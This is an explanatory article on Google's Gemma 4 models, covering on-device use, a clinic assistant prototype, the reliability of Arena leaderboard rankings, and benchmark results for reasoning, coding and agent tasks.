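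Google was still testing newer versions at that point. On 6 November, the Japanese blog Jetstream reported that the Pixel 11 had received a setting for trying preview models, including Gemini Nano 4 (石井, 2026, *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*).

Some coverage treated Nano 4 as necessary for Gemini Intelligence, Google's name for its newest AI features on premium Android phones. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, noted that these features require at least 12 GB of RAM and suggested that Nano 4 support might further separate old devices from new ones. In August, only the Pixel 11 had Rambler, which turns hesitant speech into clean text.

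In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that the features were coming to more phones, including the Pixel 10, which Google had just listed under the older Nano. So a phone can apparently have Gemini Intelligence without Nano 4.

Owners of a Pixel 10 can also run Gemma 4 itself. According to *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026), Google released a version of E2B in July for the AI chip in Pixel phones. The model can plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart home devices without an internet connection.

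### What offline use offers

Offline use protects private data as long as the app doesn't send it elsewhere. In AI Edge Gallery, the model always runs on the device, but a tool may still contact the internet (AI Engineer, 2026). If a user asks for a map of a clinic's location, the map service may receive that location even though the app never sends the conversation to Google's servers.

Developers also pay no server fee for each request, so a free app can offer AI features without its costs rising with every user. But the model takes up storage on the user's phone and drains its battery.

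Offline use can matter most where connections are poor or expensive. Ren's assistant is meant for clinics in Zanzibar, where nurses often lack full midwifery training and can't rely on the internet. The assistant searches 87 clinical guideline documents on the device, gives the three most relevant passages to E4B, and returns an answer with citations. It is a research prototype, and a planned field test didn't take place.

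Ren chose E4B for safety, although Gemma 3n was more helpful. When given the correct passages, E4B contradicted them or added unsupported claims in about 3% of answers. That was half Gemma 3n's rate and close to that of Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model.

### What small size costs

E4B's answers stayed close to the source, but its medical advice was still weak. In Ren's tests, a server model with 30 billion parameters scored about five times as high as E4B on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with grading criteria written by doctors. The retrieved passages didn't help E4B on average, and its answers contained slightly more of the key facts without them.

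Small changes in wording could also alter the advice. When a question mentioned "severe nausea" in pregnancy, the search returned a passage on treatment, and E4B's answer named suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term for the same condition, the search returned a definition instead, and the answer recommended only an "antiemetic", without naming one.

The technical report shows how much more the small models struggle with long texts and with tools. Besides RULER, it includes GraphWalks, in which the model has to trace paths through a long list of connections, and Tau2, which simulates customer service. In Tau2 the model talks to a customer and uses the company's software:

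| Test | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 32K tokens | 83.0 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| RULER, 128K tokens | 70.4 | 86.6 | 96.4 |
| GraphWalks, up to 128K tokens | 4.1 | 50.9 | 82.3 |
| Tau2, airline | 31.0 | 52.0 | 75.0 |
| Tau2, retail | 34.6 | 67.1 | 86.4 |
| Tau2, telecom | 19.7 | 18.4 | 69.3 |

E2B can still find many facts in a 128K-token text, but it fails almost completely when it has to follow a chain of connections. E4B is much better at this and is probably worth the extra memory for long documents.

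Long prompts also take time to process. At the speeds in Google's tests, E2B would take over half a minute to process a 128K-token prompt on the Galaxy's graphics processor and 16 minutes on the Raspberry Pi. The real times would be longer, because processing slows down as the prompt grows.

Software faults can further reduce the usable context length. Google adjusted the models to run reliably with 16-bit numbers, but Ren found that E4B's output deteriorated beyond about 5,000 tokens when a graphics processor computed attention at 16-bit precision. The medical assistant therefore limits its context to 4,096 tokens, 1/32 of the advertised window.

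*Gemma 4 E2B + LiteRT-LM 0.10.x on Mali GPU*, a post on Google's forum, reports a similar gap with tools. The developers tested E2B on 14 simple functions that required different numbers of input values. E2B succeeded in 87–100% of cases with zero or one value, 43–67% with three text values, and none with four. On the graphics processor, 6–9% of all cases also failed because the output was too garbled for the software to read, which didn't happen on the main processor.

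LiteRT-LM can force the model to keep to a valid format, but the values may still be wrong. The developers raised the success rate from zero to 47% by simplifying the task, splitting one function with four values into four functions with two values each.

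## What does third place among open models on Arena mean?

At launch, Arena's voters liked Gemma 4 31B about as much as the best open-weight models, some of them over 20 times its size. Its exact rank means little, because only six points separated the top four open models on Google's chart, and Gemma 4's margin of error was about nine points. Within a week, a new model had pushed it down to fourth. By late November it was 84th on Arena's full list of open and closed models, although its score had hardly changed since April.

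### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Because visitors write their own prompts, developers have no fixed set of questions to train on.

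A simple count of wins would flatter models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one score. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores, *d*:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The software calculates the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Suppose model A wins 64% of its contests with B, and B wins 64% of its contests with C. The formula puts A 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

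For a gap of 5 points, 10^(−5/400) is about 0.972, and 1/1.972 gives a win rate of 50.7%. For 85 points, the same steps give 1/1.613, or 62%. The table applies the formula to Gemma 4 and leaves ties aside:

| Comparison | Gap | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 over Gemma 4 31B, April | 5 | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B over 26B-A4B, June | 13 | 52% |
| Gemma 4 31B over Qwen3.5-27B, April | 48 | 57% |
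| Gemini 4 Carbon over Gemma 4 31B, November | 74 | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B over Gemma 3 27B, June | 85 | 62% |

Arena removes some votes before calculating scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a limit on repeats of the most common prompts removes about 10% of votes. Arena also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns.

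### The ranking at launch

Google published a chart with these scores for the leading open models:

| Model | Arena score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1456 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1455 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1451 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1450 |

A table on the same page gives 2 April scores of 1452 for 31B and 1441 for 26B-A4B, which came sixth among open models.

Google gave no margins of error, but the blog post *Gemma 4 Is Here* (dodistyo, 2026) lists Arena scores of 1452 ± 9 for Gemma 4 31B and 1449 ± 6 for Qwen 3.5 397B. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the 3-point gap is √(9² + 6²), or about 11 points. Gemma 4 could therefore have been anywhere from 14 points ahead of Qwen to 8 points behind it, which is too wide a range to tell which model deserved third place and which fourth. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also scored too close to Gemma 4 to be reliably ranked against it.

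More votes would help, but Arena would need nearly 19,000 votes on a single pair of models to confirm a true gap of 5 points from direct contests between them. By mid-November, Gemma 4 31B had 6,130 votes against all its opponents combined.

Arena ranked the model third among open models and 27th among all models, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space (2026). Some people have also misread this as third place overall. Dodistyo's table, for example, lists the model as "#3 overall" in a column about open models.

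### The rank since April

| Date in 2026 | Score of Gemma 4 31B | Place among all models | Place among open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 1452 ± 9 | 27th | 3rd |
| 8 April | Not given | 29th | 4th |
| 19 June | 1451 ± 8 | 43rd | 8th |
| Mid-November | 1452 ± 7 | 79th | 16th |
| 22 November | Not given | 84th | Not given |

Gemma 4 held third place among open models for five days, until Arena added GLM 5.1 on 7 April. GLM 5.1 ranked 14th overall the next day, according to MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), the bank's copy of Arena's top 40.

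The June figures come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which correctly calls 31B the leading dense open model on Arena, since the seven open entries above it were all mixtures of experts. Kimi K2.5 Thinking was ahead of Gemma 4 at launch but one point behind it in June.

The ranking among open models includes every entry without a proprietary licence, so one developer can hold several places. Of the 15 such entries above Gemma 4 on Arena's mid-November list, five came from the Chinese company Z.ai. Only one of the 15, from Tencent, was under Apache 2.0, and it led Gemma 4 by two points.

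On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models, placing Gemma 4 31B 84th, Gemma 4 26B-A4B 107th and Gemma 3 27B 211th. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points.

Gemma 4 fell in the rankings because better models arrived and because many models have similar scores. In mid-November, only 25 points separated 60th place from 100th, and Arena estimated that Gemma 4 31B belonged somewhere between the two. Rankings based on subsets of the votes were even less certain. In May, AITNTNews (2026) listed a score of 1461 ± 11 for English prompts, which put the model anywhere from 15th to 61st.

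Gemma 4 31B has also received only 6,130 votes, while seven of its ten nearest neighbours on the mid-November list had over 30,000 each. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so the fall in the model's margin from 9 points to 7 implies that roughly 60% of its votes had been cast by launch. Arena has apparently shown the model only rarely since then.

### Private testing before release

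Google dated its chart 1 April, the day before the release, so the votes behind it must have come from anonymous tests. AI Productivity's *Google's Gemma 4 Spotted Testing on Arena* reported that a model codenamed "significant-otter" had identified itself on Arena as Gemma 4.

Arena lets developers test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result, which can inflate scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Arena contests and 243 models, and found that a few large developers had done such testing. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

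A developer can gain from picking the highest-scoring of several variants even if they are all equally good. If it tests ten, each with a margin of error of 9 points, chance will raise some scores and lower others, and the highest will on average be about 7 points too high. That is more than the gap between first and fourth place among open models when Gemma 4 came out.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades to zero as new votes come in. It also said that any developer could test several variants, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

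In one disputed result, a model scored 1069 in one test and 1054 in another. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could be noise. That is a fair defence of the ranking method, but noise also allows a developer with many variants to pick a lucky score.

The tested model may also differ from the one people can use. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on Arena. The version Meta released publicly ranked 260th in November 2026.

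Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them. The right-hand column follows Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as it stood on 30 April:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retractions | Developers get the results of anonymous tests privately and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's system |
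| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters fairly | Usually equal chances, but more for new and leading models; the scoring adjusts for this |
| List all removed models | A public list of models retired from voting |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous tests as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, though LMArena had earlier proposed 2,000 new ones. Under this rule, Gemma 4's launch score should have been preliminary, but Google didn't mention that when it announced third place.

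Google also doesn't say in its launch post how many variants of Gemma 4 it tested. The score has stayed within a point of its launch value, which suggests that choosing among variants did little to raise it. This is only moderate evidence, because most of the votes behind the November score seem to date from before the release.

### Unequal access to data

Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. Developers receive prompts and votes from their models' contests. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

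Developers can use such data to tailor a model to Arena's visitors. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model to judge answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment shows that a model can learn what suits this kind of prompt, but not how many points this would add to its leaderboard score.

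Arena's organisers see sharing data as a benefit because it helps developers learn what millions of people prefer. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed releasing all the data so that every developer has the same chance. Arena releases only a fraction to the public. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* confirms that it still gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models.

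Google has been one of the largest recipients of Arena data, but it has published so little about Gemma 4's post-training that outsiders can't tell whether Google used Arena conversations in it.

Both sides of the dispute have their own interests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has many authors from Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena's operators sell private evaluations to the developers they rank, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

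### Style, voters and easy prompts

Voters may prefer a long, neatly formatted answer even if a shorter one is just as good. Arena's main text ranking corrects for this by estimating how much features such as length and formatting sway voters, then removing that effect from the scores. Arena also publishes a ranking without the correction.

The correction works only for features that Arena can measure, and it is harder to adjust for a confident or flattering tone. Someone who asks about the small print of an insurance policy may not notice that the more fluent answer is wrong. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences.

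Arena's voters aren't a representative sample of the public either. They choose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and many seem to be programmers. In November, Arena (2026) classed 3.1 million of its 9.2 million text votes, about a third, as software and IT. Willison quoted a remark from Meta in 2025 that Arena is skewed towards uses unlike those of ordinary people. Meta had reason to play down the leaderboard after the trouble with Maverick, but the share of software prompts supports its point.

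Many prompts are also too easy to show which model is more capable. If both models can answer a question correctly, the vote depends on tone and presentation. Arena classes about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. In November 2025 it introduced a separate ranking for the expert prompts, which it says separates the models more sharply.

The mix has since become somewhat harder. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and it has counted these votes since May. These conversations tend to be longer and involve more coding. They also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one the voter had been chatting with had an advantage. Arena now corrects for both.

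### What the score supports

The improvement over Gemma 3 is beyond reasonable doubt. Allowing for June's margins of error, Gemma 4 31B leads the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 76 to 94 points, far more than LMArena estimates private testing can add. That lead corresponds to a win rate of 61–63%, so voters would still prefer the older model's answer almost two times in five.

The score also supports most of Google's launch claim that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size". In Google's chart, Gemma 4 scores higher than DeepSeek V3.2 (1425) and Mistral Large 3 (1416), which each have about 670 billion parameters. It at best tied with the strongest large models.

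These comparisons use total parameters, which favours Gemma 4 31B because it is dense. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, about thirty times as many, but uses only 32 billion per token, so the two models do a similar amount of computation. Gemma 4 mainly saves memory, which helps people who want to run a model on one graphics card.

For ordinary chat, 26B-A4B seems to be nearly as good as 31B. Voters would be expected to prefer the larger model only about 52% of the time, and the smaller one is several times faster without a drafter.

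The Arena score is a poor guide to coding or other technical work. Qwen3.5-27B scored 48 points below Gemma 4 31B, but dodistyo found it slightly ahead on four of six automated benchmarks and kept it as a first choice for code.

The score also doesn't cover every form of Gemma 4. Arena's changelog lists only 31B and 26B-A4B, so third place doesn't apply to 12B or the phone models. Google's chart labels both entries as "thinking". People who turn thinking mode off, or run a quantised copy, may get answers that Arena's voters would have rated lower.

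## How well does Gemma 4 reason, write code and act as an agent?

Gemma 4 31B solves about nine in ten problems from a hard school mathematics competition and does well on short programming problems, but it is much less reliable on long tasks with many steps. In Google's tests, it completed 86.4% of simulated retail service tasks but only 36.0% of hard command-line tasks. Independent tests mostly agree with Google's figures, although one gives a clearly lower score for telecom support. The best closed models of late 2026 are far ahead; on an independent index of difficult work, the leader scores 65 and Gemma 4 31B scores 4.

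### Google's results

Six of the tests in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* cover the main abilities:

- **AIME 2026:** 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps.
- **GPQA Diamond:** graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Guessing would score about 25%.
- **LiveCodeBench v6:** problems from programming contests. The model's code has to pass a set of tests.
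- **Terminal Bench Hard:** technical jobs that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- **Tau2:** simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The table gives the average of the three.
- **MRCR:** finding the right one of eight similar items in a conversation of 128K tokens.

| Test | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
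| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Tau2, average | 76.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 45.8 | 28.4 | 16.2 |
| MRCR, 128K tokens | 66.4 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 13.5 |

The AIME scores are consistent with four attempts at each of the 30 problems. If so, 31B got 107 of 120 answers right, 26B-A4B got 106 and Gemma 3 got 25. The competition takes place each February, so the 2026 problems didn't exist when Google's pre-training data ended in January 2025. The post-training data may be more recent.

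The 26B-A4B model, which some people choose for its speed, nearly matches 31B on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench but falls well behind on harder or longer tasks. Its Codeforces rating, a chess-style measure of skill in programming contests, is 1718, compared with 2150 for 31B. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests agent work, it scores less than half as much as 31B and slightly less than 12B.

According to the Gemma Team, E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. That is fair for the tests in the table, where E2B is ahead on everything except Terminal Bench Hard. But E2B scores 60.0 on MMLU Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, against 67.6 for Gemma 3 27B.

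### How much thinking mode adds

Google DeepMind ran these tests on Gemma 4 with thinking mode on. Gemma 3 has no such mode, and the model card labels Gemma 3's column "no think". The difference in scores therefore reflects both a better model and more time spent on each answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many AI models, tested the 31B model with thinking on and with thinking off. Its Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. In April, the company gave the 31B model a score of 39 with thinking on and gave Gemma 3 27B a score of 10 (*Gemma 4: Google on the American open weights frontier*, 2026). Two sites republish its detailed scores, one with thinking off (*Gemma 4 31B (Non-reasoning)*) and one with thinking on (Dataconomy's *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning)* (2026)). In the table below, the Gemma 3 scores other than the index come from the technical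 report. IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions, SciCode asks for scientific programs, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | 31B, thinking off | 31B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, April | 10 | 32.3 | 39.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 76.3 | 85.7 |
| SciCode | 21.0 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| IFBench | 32.0 | 53.5 | 75.6 |
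| Humanity's Last Exam | Not given | 11.5 | 22.7 |
| Reasoning over long documents | Not given | 36.0 | 62.0 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 4.0 | 30.3 | 36.4 |
| Tau2, telecom | 3.1 | 65.5 | 59.9 |

About three quarters of the improvement on the index remains when thinking is turned off. The share is similar for GPQA and Terminal Bench Hard, higher for SciCode and about half for IFBench. The small models show a similar pattern. Without thinking, E4B scores 14.8 on the index, according to Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Non-reasoning)* (2026). It scores 19 with thinking, and its Gemma 3n predecessor scored 6. E2B scores 12.1 without thinking, according to Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), and 15 with it, while its predecessor scored 5.

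Google hasn't published an AIME score with thinking off. If AIME followed the same pattern as the index, about 50 of the 68 points gained since Gemma 3 would remain without thinking. The true figure is probably lower, because competition problems need long chains of working. Even a score with thinking off wouldn't completely separate the two causes, because the model can still write out steps in its ordinary answer, and the training that taught it to reason at length may also have improved its short answers.

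Some of Gemma 4's gains don't depend on thinking mode, which the Gemma Team switched off for most of its long-context tests. One of the tests run without it, LOFT, requires the model to retrieve the right passages from 128K tokens of text. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.5, compared with 8.6 for Gemma 3 27B.

Other researchers have found that the benefit depends on the task:

- **Counting in long texts.** Thinking helped most here. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Gemma had to find the record at a given position in a list, or count the records in a category. Thinking raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 78.0% on the first task and from 30.3% to 61.7% on the second, with 300 inputs for each. It still did worse with later positions and larger counts.
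- **Judging answers.** *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used 31B to choose between good and bad answers to 32 questions. Up to 1,024 tokens of thinking raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 80.1%, a small gain on a small sample.
- **Working with single characters.** Thinking made almost no difference to 31B in *SyntaxBench* (2026), whose tasks include recognising palindromes.
- **Judging 3D scenes.** *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives 26B-A4B 53.2% with thinking and 56.8% without, a difference within the margins of error. The 31B model scored 61.4% without thinking. E4B scored 51.0%, and its other figures suggest that it gave the same answer to every question.

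These results are consistent with the idea that written reasoning helps when the model has to keep track of intermediate results, as in counting, but does little when the difficulty is in reading the letters or seeing the image correctly.

### The cost in tokens and time

Artificial Analysis reports that the 31B model takes about 27 seconds to begin its answer with thinking on and 3.6 seconds with it off. The two figures come from different online services, so part of the gap may be due to the hosts. For 26B-A4B, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B* gives medians across several hosts of 26.6 seconds with thinking on and 1.9 seconds with it off.

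*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured how much written reasoning slows a small model labelled "Gemma4-8B" in the paper (apparently E4B, which has eight billion parameters in total). When choosing between options, the model took 0.77 seconds to answer directly and 8.3 seconds, almost 11 times as long, when the prompt asked for written reasoning first.

Hosts charge about $0.40 per million output tokens for 31B, so a thousand tokens of reasoning cost about 0.04 cents. The wait is a bigger drawback than the price, because they take 25 seconds to generate at the 40 tokens per second that Jarvislabs measured without a drafter.

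Gemma 4 31B reasons more briefly than many similar models. It generated 39 million tokens during the April index tests, while Qwen3.5 27B, which scored three points higher, generated 98 million. A developer with a slow computer might reasonably prefer Gemma 4 31B despite its lower score.

### How a function call works

An agent acts through function calls. Suppose a shop wants Gemma 4 to answer questions about orders. The developer declares a function, find_order, that takes only the order number as input. Special markers around the declaration separate it from ordinary instructions.

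When a customer asks about order 4471, the model writes find_order{order_number: 4471} between another pair of markers and stops. The shop's software looks up the order and adds the result, such as "shipped on 3 May", to the text. The model then writes a reply to the customer.

The model has no direct access to the shop's database. The developer's software controls whether each call runs, so the developer can have it refuse a refund above a certain amount or ask a member of staff to approve the refund.

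In a longer task, this cycle repeats, and each result may change the next step. Developers should keep the model's reasoning between calls, because otherwise the model would have to work out its plan again from the results alone.

A correctly formatted function call can still contain wrong information. In the technical report's train-ticket example, the model enters Athens as the departure city, though the user has mentioned only Rome. Google probably shortened the example, since the function's declaration is also empty. A real booking system would accept the call and search for trains from the wrong city.

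Small error rates also add up. If each call had a 95% chance of being right and one mistake ruined the whole task, a task with 20 calls would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Good agents correct some of their mistakes, but a long task still has more chances to fail than a single exam question.

### Uneven results in agent work

In Tau2, the three larger models do about equally well with airline customers but differ widely in telecom:

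| Tau2 | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 39.0 |
| Retail | 86.4 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 6.6 |
| Telecom | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 3.1 |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the model can operate the system. In the telecom tasks, the customer also controls a device, such as a phone with the wrong settings. The model must find the fault by asking the customer to check things, then explain the repair step by step. It can fail by giving unclear instructions, even if it knows the solution.

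Terminal Bench Hard requires even more independence, since nobody supplies missing information. The model has to inspect the computer, run commands, read the error messages and decide when the job is finished. The 31B model scored 36.0%, nine times Gemma 3's score, but still failed almost two out of three tasks.

A LiveCodeBench contest problem states everything the program must do, and a correct solution may be a page long. In a real project, a coding assistant has to find the relevant files first, then change them without breaking the rest of the program.

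Artificial Analysis has since run 31B on other agent tests. The model found the cause of 37.3% of faults in a test of server systems and completed 28.3% of tasks in a test of business operations. It scored only 14.8% on τ³-Banking, a newer customer service test, so the 86.4% for retail is not a general success rate for customer service.

Search helps the larger models answer questions that require knowledge. When the Gemma Team let the models use search, 31B's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 19.5% to 26.5%, and 26B-A4B's rose from 8.7% to 17.2%.

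### Where Google's own pages disagree

Google's product page for Gemma 4 gives 31B a score of 85.2% on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages. In the technical report and the model card, 85.2% is the score on MMLU Pro, which is in English, and the MMMLU score is 88.4%. The other models' scores in that row of the product page also match MMLU Pro, so Google must have mislabelled the row, understating Gemma 4's multilingual ability.

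The Tau2 scores for the small models are harder to reconcile:

| Source | E4B, retail | E2B, retail | E4B, average | E2B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | 67.1 | 34.6 | 45.8 | 28.4 |
| Product page | 57.5 | 29.4 | Not given | Not given |
| Model card | Not given | Not given | 42.2 | 24.5 |

The technical report doesn't list averages, but they can be calculated from its scores for the three industries. Replacing the report's retail scores with the lower ones gives averages of 42.6 for E4B and 26.7 for E2B, which still don't match the model card's, so at least one other score must differ too. Google may have repeated the tests before it published the report in July, but it hasn't explained the change. The three sources agree on the scores of 31B, 26B-A4B and Gemma 3.

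### Languages and unfamiliar material

On MMMLU, 12B scores 83.4%, E4B 76.6% and E2B 67.4%, compared with 70.7% for Gemma 3 27B. MMMLU tests school and university subjects in multiple languages, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model writes naturally in each one.

MTOB is a more unusual test. The model receives a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia, and then has to translate sentences. It can hardly have learned the language in training, so the test shows how well it can use a long reference text. The Gemma Team scored the translations by their overlap with correct ones, with thinking off:

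| Material in the prompt | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into Kalamang, half the book | 52.9 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| Into Kalamang, whole book | 54.3 | 48.9 | 41.9 |
| From Kalamang, half the book | 48.6 | 45.0 | 37.3 |
| From Kalamang, whole book | 46.2 | 42.7 | 32.9 |

The whole book fills most of the 256K-token window. 31B did slightly better with the whole book in one direction, but in every other case the models did better with half of it. Developers who put long manuals into a prompt may get better results by selecting the relevant chapters first.

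### Independent checks

Developers choose the prompts and settings for their own tests. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, warns that scores from Google and from Qwen's developers support only a rough comparison, because they don't come from one independent set-up. Artificial Analysis tests all models in the same way. The table uses its April scores for 31B where it has since revised them:

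| Test | 31B, Google | 31B, Artificial Analysis | 26B-A4B, Google | 26B-A4B, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 85.7 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| MMMU Pro (questions with images) | 76.9 | 73 | 73.8 | 69 |
| Tau2, telecom | 69.3 | 59.9 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 36.0 | 36.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| SciCode | 43.0 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
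| IFBench | 76.0 | 75.6 | 72.0 | 72.4 |

The GPQA results are close, with a gap for 31B of about three answers out of 198. Artificial Analysis found lower scores on questions with images and higher ones on Humanity's Last Exam. Its score for 26B-A4B on that exam was more than twice as high, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two organisations may have used different selections of questions.

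In the last three rows, Google's scores agree almost perfectly with Artificial Analysis's, but Google may have used that company's results. For these tests, Google gives only whole numbers for all six models, and they equal Artificial Analysis's scores after rounding.

The results differ most clearly on telecom support, where 31B scored more than nine points lower than Google reported. It scored higher with thinking off, at 65.5%. The software around the model may be one cause, because thinking would be less useful if that software deletes the reasoning between function calls. The simulated customer is also a language model, and its behaviour can affect the score too.

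Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, evaluated 31B in April. The model ranked first on SAGE, an education test, with 55.0%. It scored 52.6% on questions about case law, 50.8% as a financial research agent and 61.4% on mortgage and tax documents, where it now ranks 60th of 98 models. It fixed 53.9% of the bugs in a selection from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real open-source projects.

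In these tests, a case-law question took 29 seconds, a command-line task about 14 minutes, and the financial research tasks almost an hour and a half each. Vals AI concluded that the main story was "efficiency for size, not broad frontier dominance".

### Wrong answers to factual questions

AA-Omniscience, another test from Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge and whether a model declines to answer instead of guessing. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged.

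On the current version, 31B answers 19.9% of the questions correctly. It declines or only partly answers 14.5% of the rest and gets the others wrong. Out of 100 questions, that is about 20 correct, 12 declined or partly answered, and 68 wrong, for a score of around −48.

In April, the small models did better than the large ones. E4B scored −20 and E2B −24, compared with −45 for 31B and −48 for 26B-A4B. The small models almost certainly don't store more facts, so they must have declined to answer more often.

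Gemma 4 31B still usually guesses when it lacks the answer, despite training examples that encourage it to decline some questions. Developers can put the facts in the prompt, as Ren's medical assistant does, instead of relying on the model's memory.

### The gap to the best closed models

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. Half the weight goes to coding and science, and the rest to office work and general knowledge. Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 39 to 4 because the tests changed. The median for open-weight models of similar size is 11.

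Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model a score of 65, the highest in November. The next table compares 31B with the best closed models on individual tests. The first six results for closed models date from October. The last two are for Claude Fable 5.1 and come from a September review by Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Test | Gemma 4 31B | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
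| HLE-Diamond (a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam) | 7.2% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (research-level physics) | 4.0% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 6.0% | 33% (Muse Wonder Full) |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in online business software) | 4.9% | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software projects) | 0% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
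| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work on the command line) | 0% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.6% | 59.1% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 43.4% | 91.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

The zeros partly reflect strict marking. In FrontierCode, a model gets no credit for a change that fails any essential check, and in Terminal-Bench-Science, it must pass every test for a task. Most open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried scored under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The older Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a better measure of what 31B can do. On that benchmark, 31B completes a little under half as many tasks as the best closed model.

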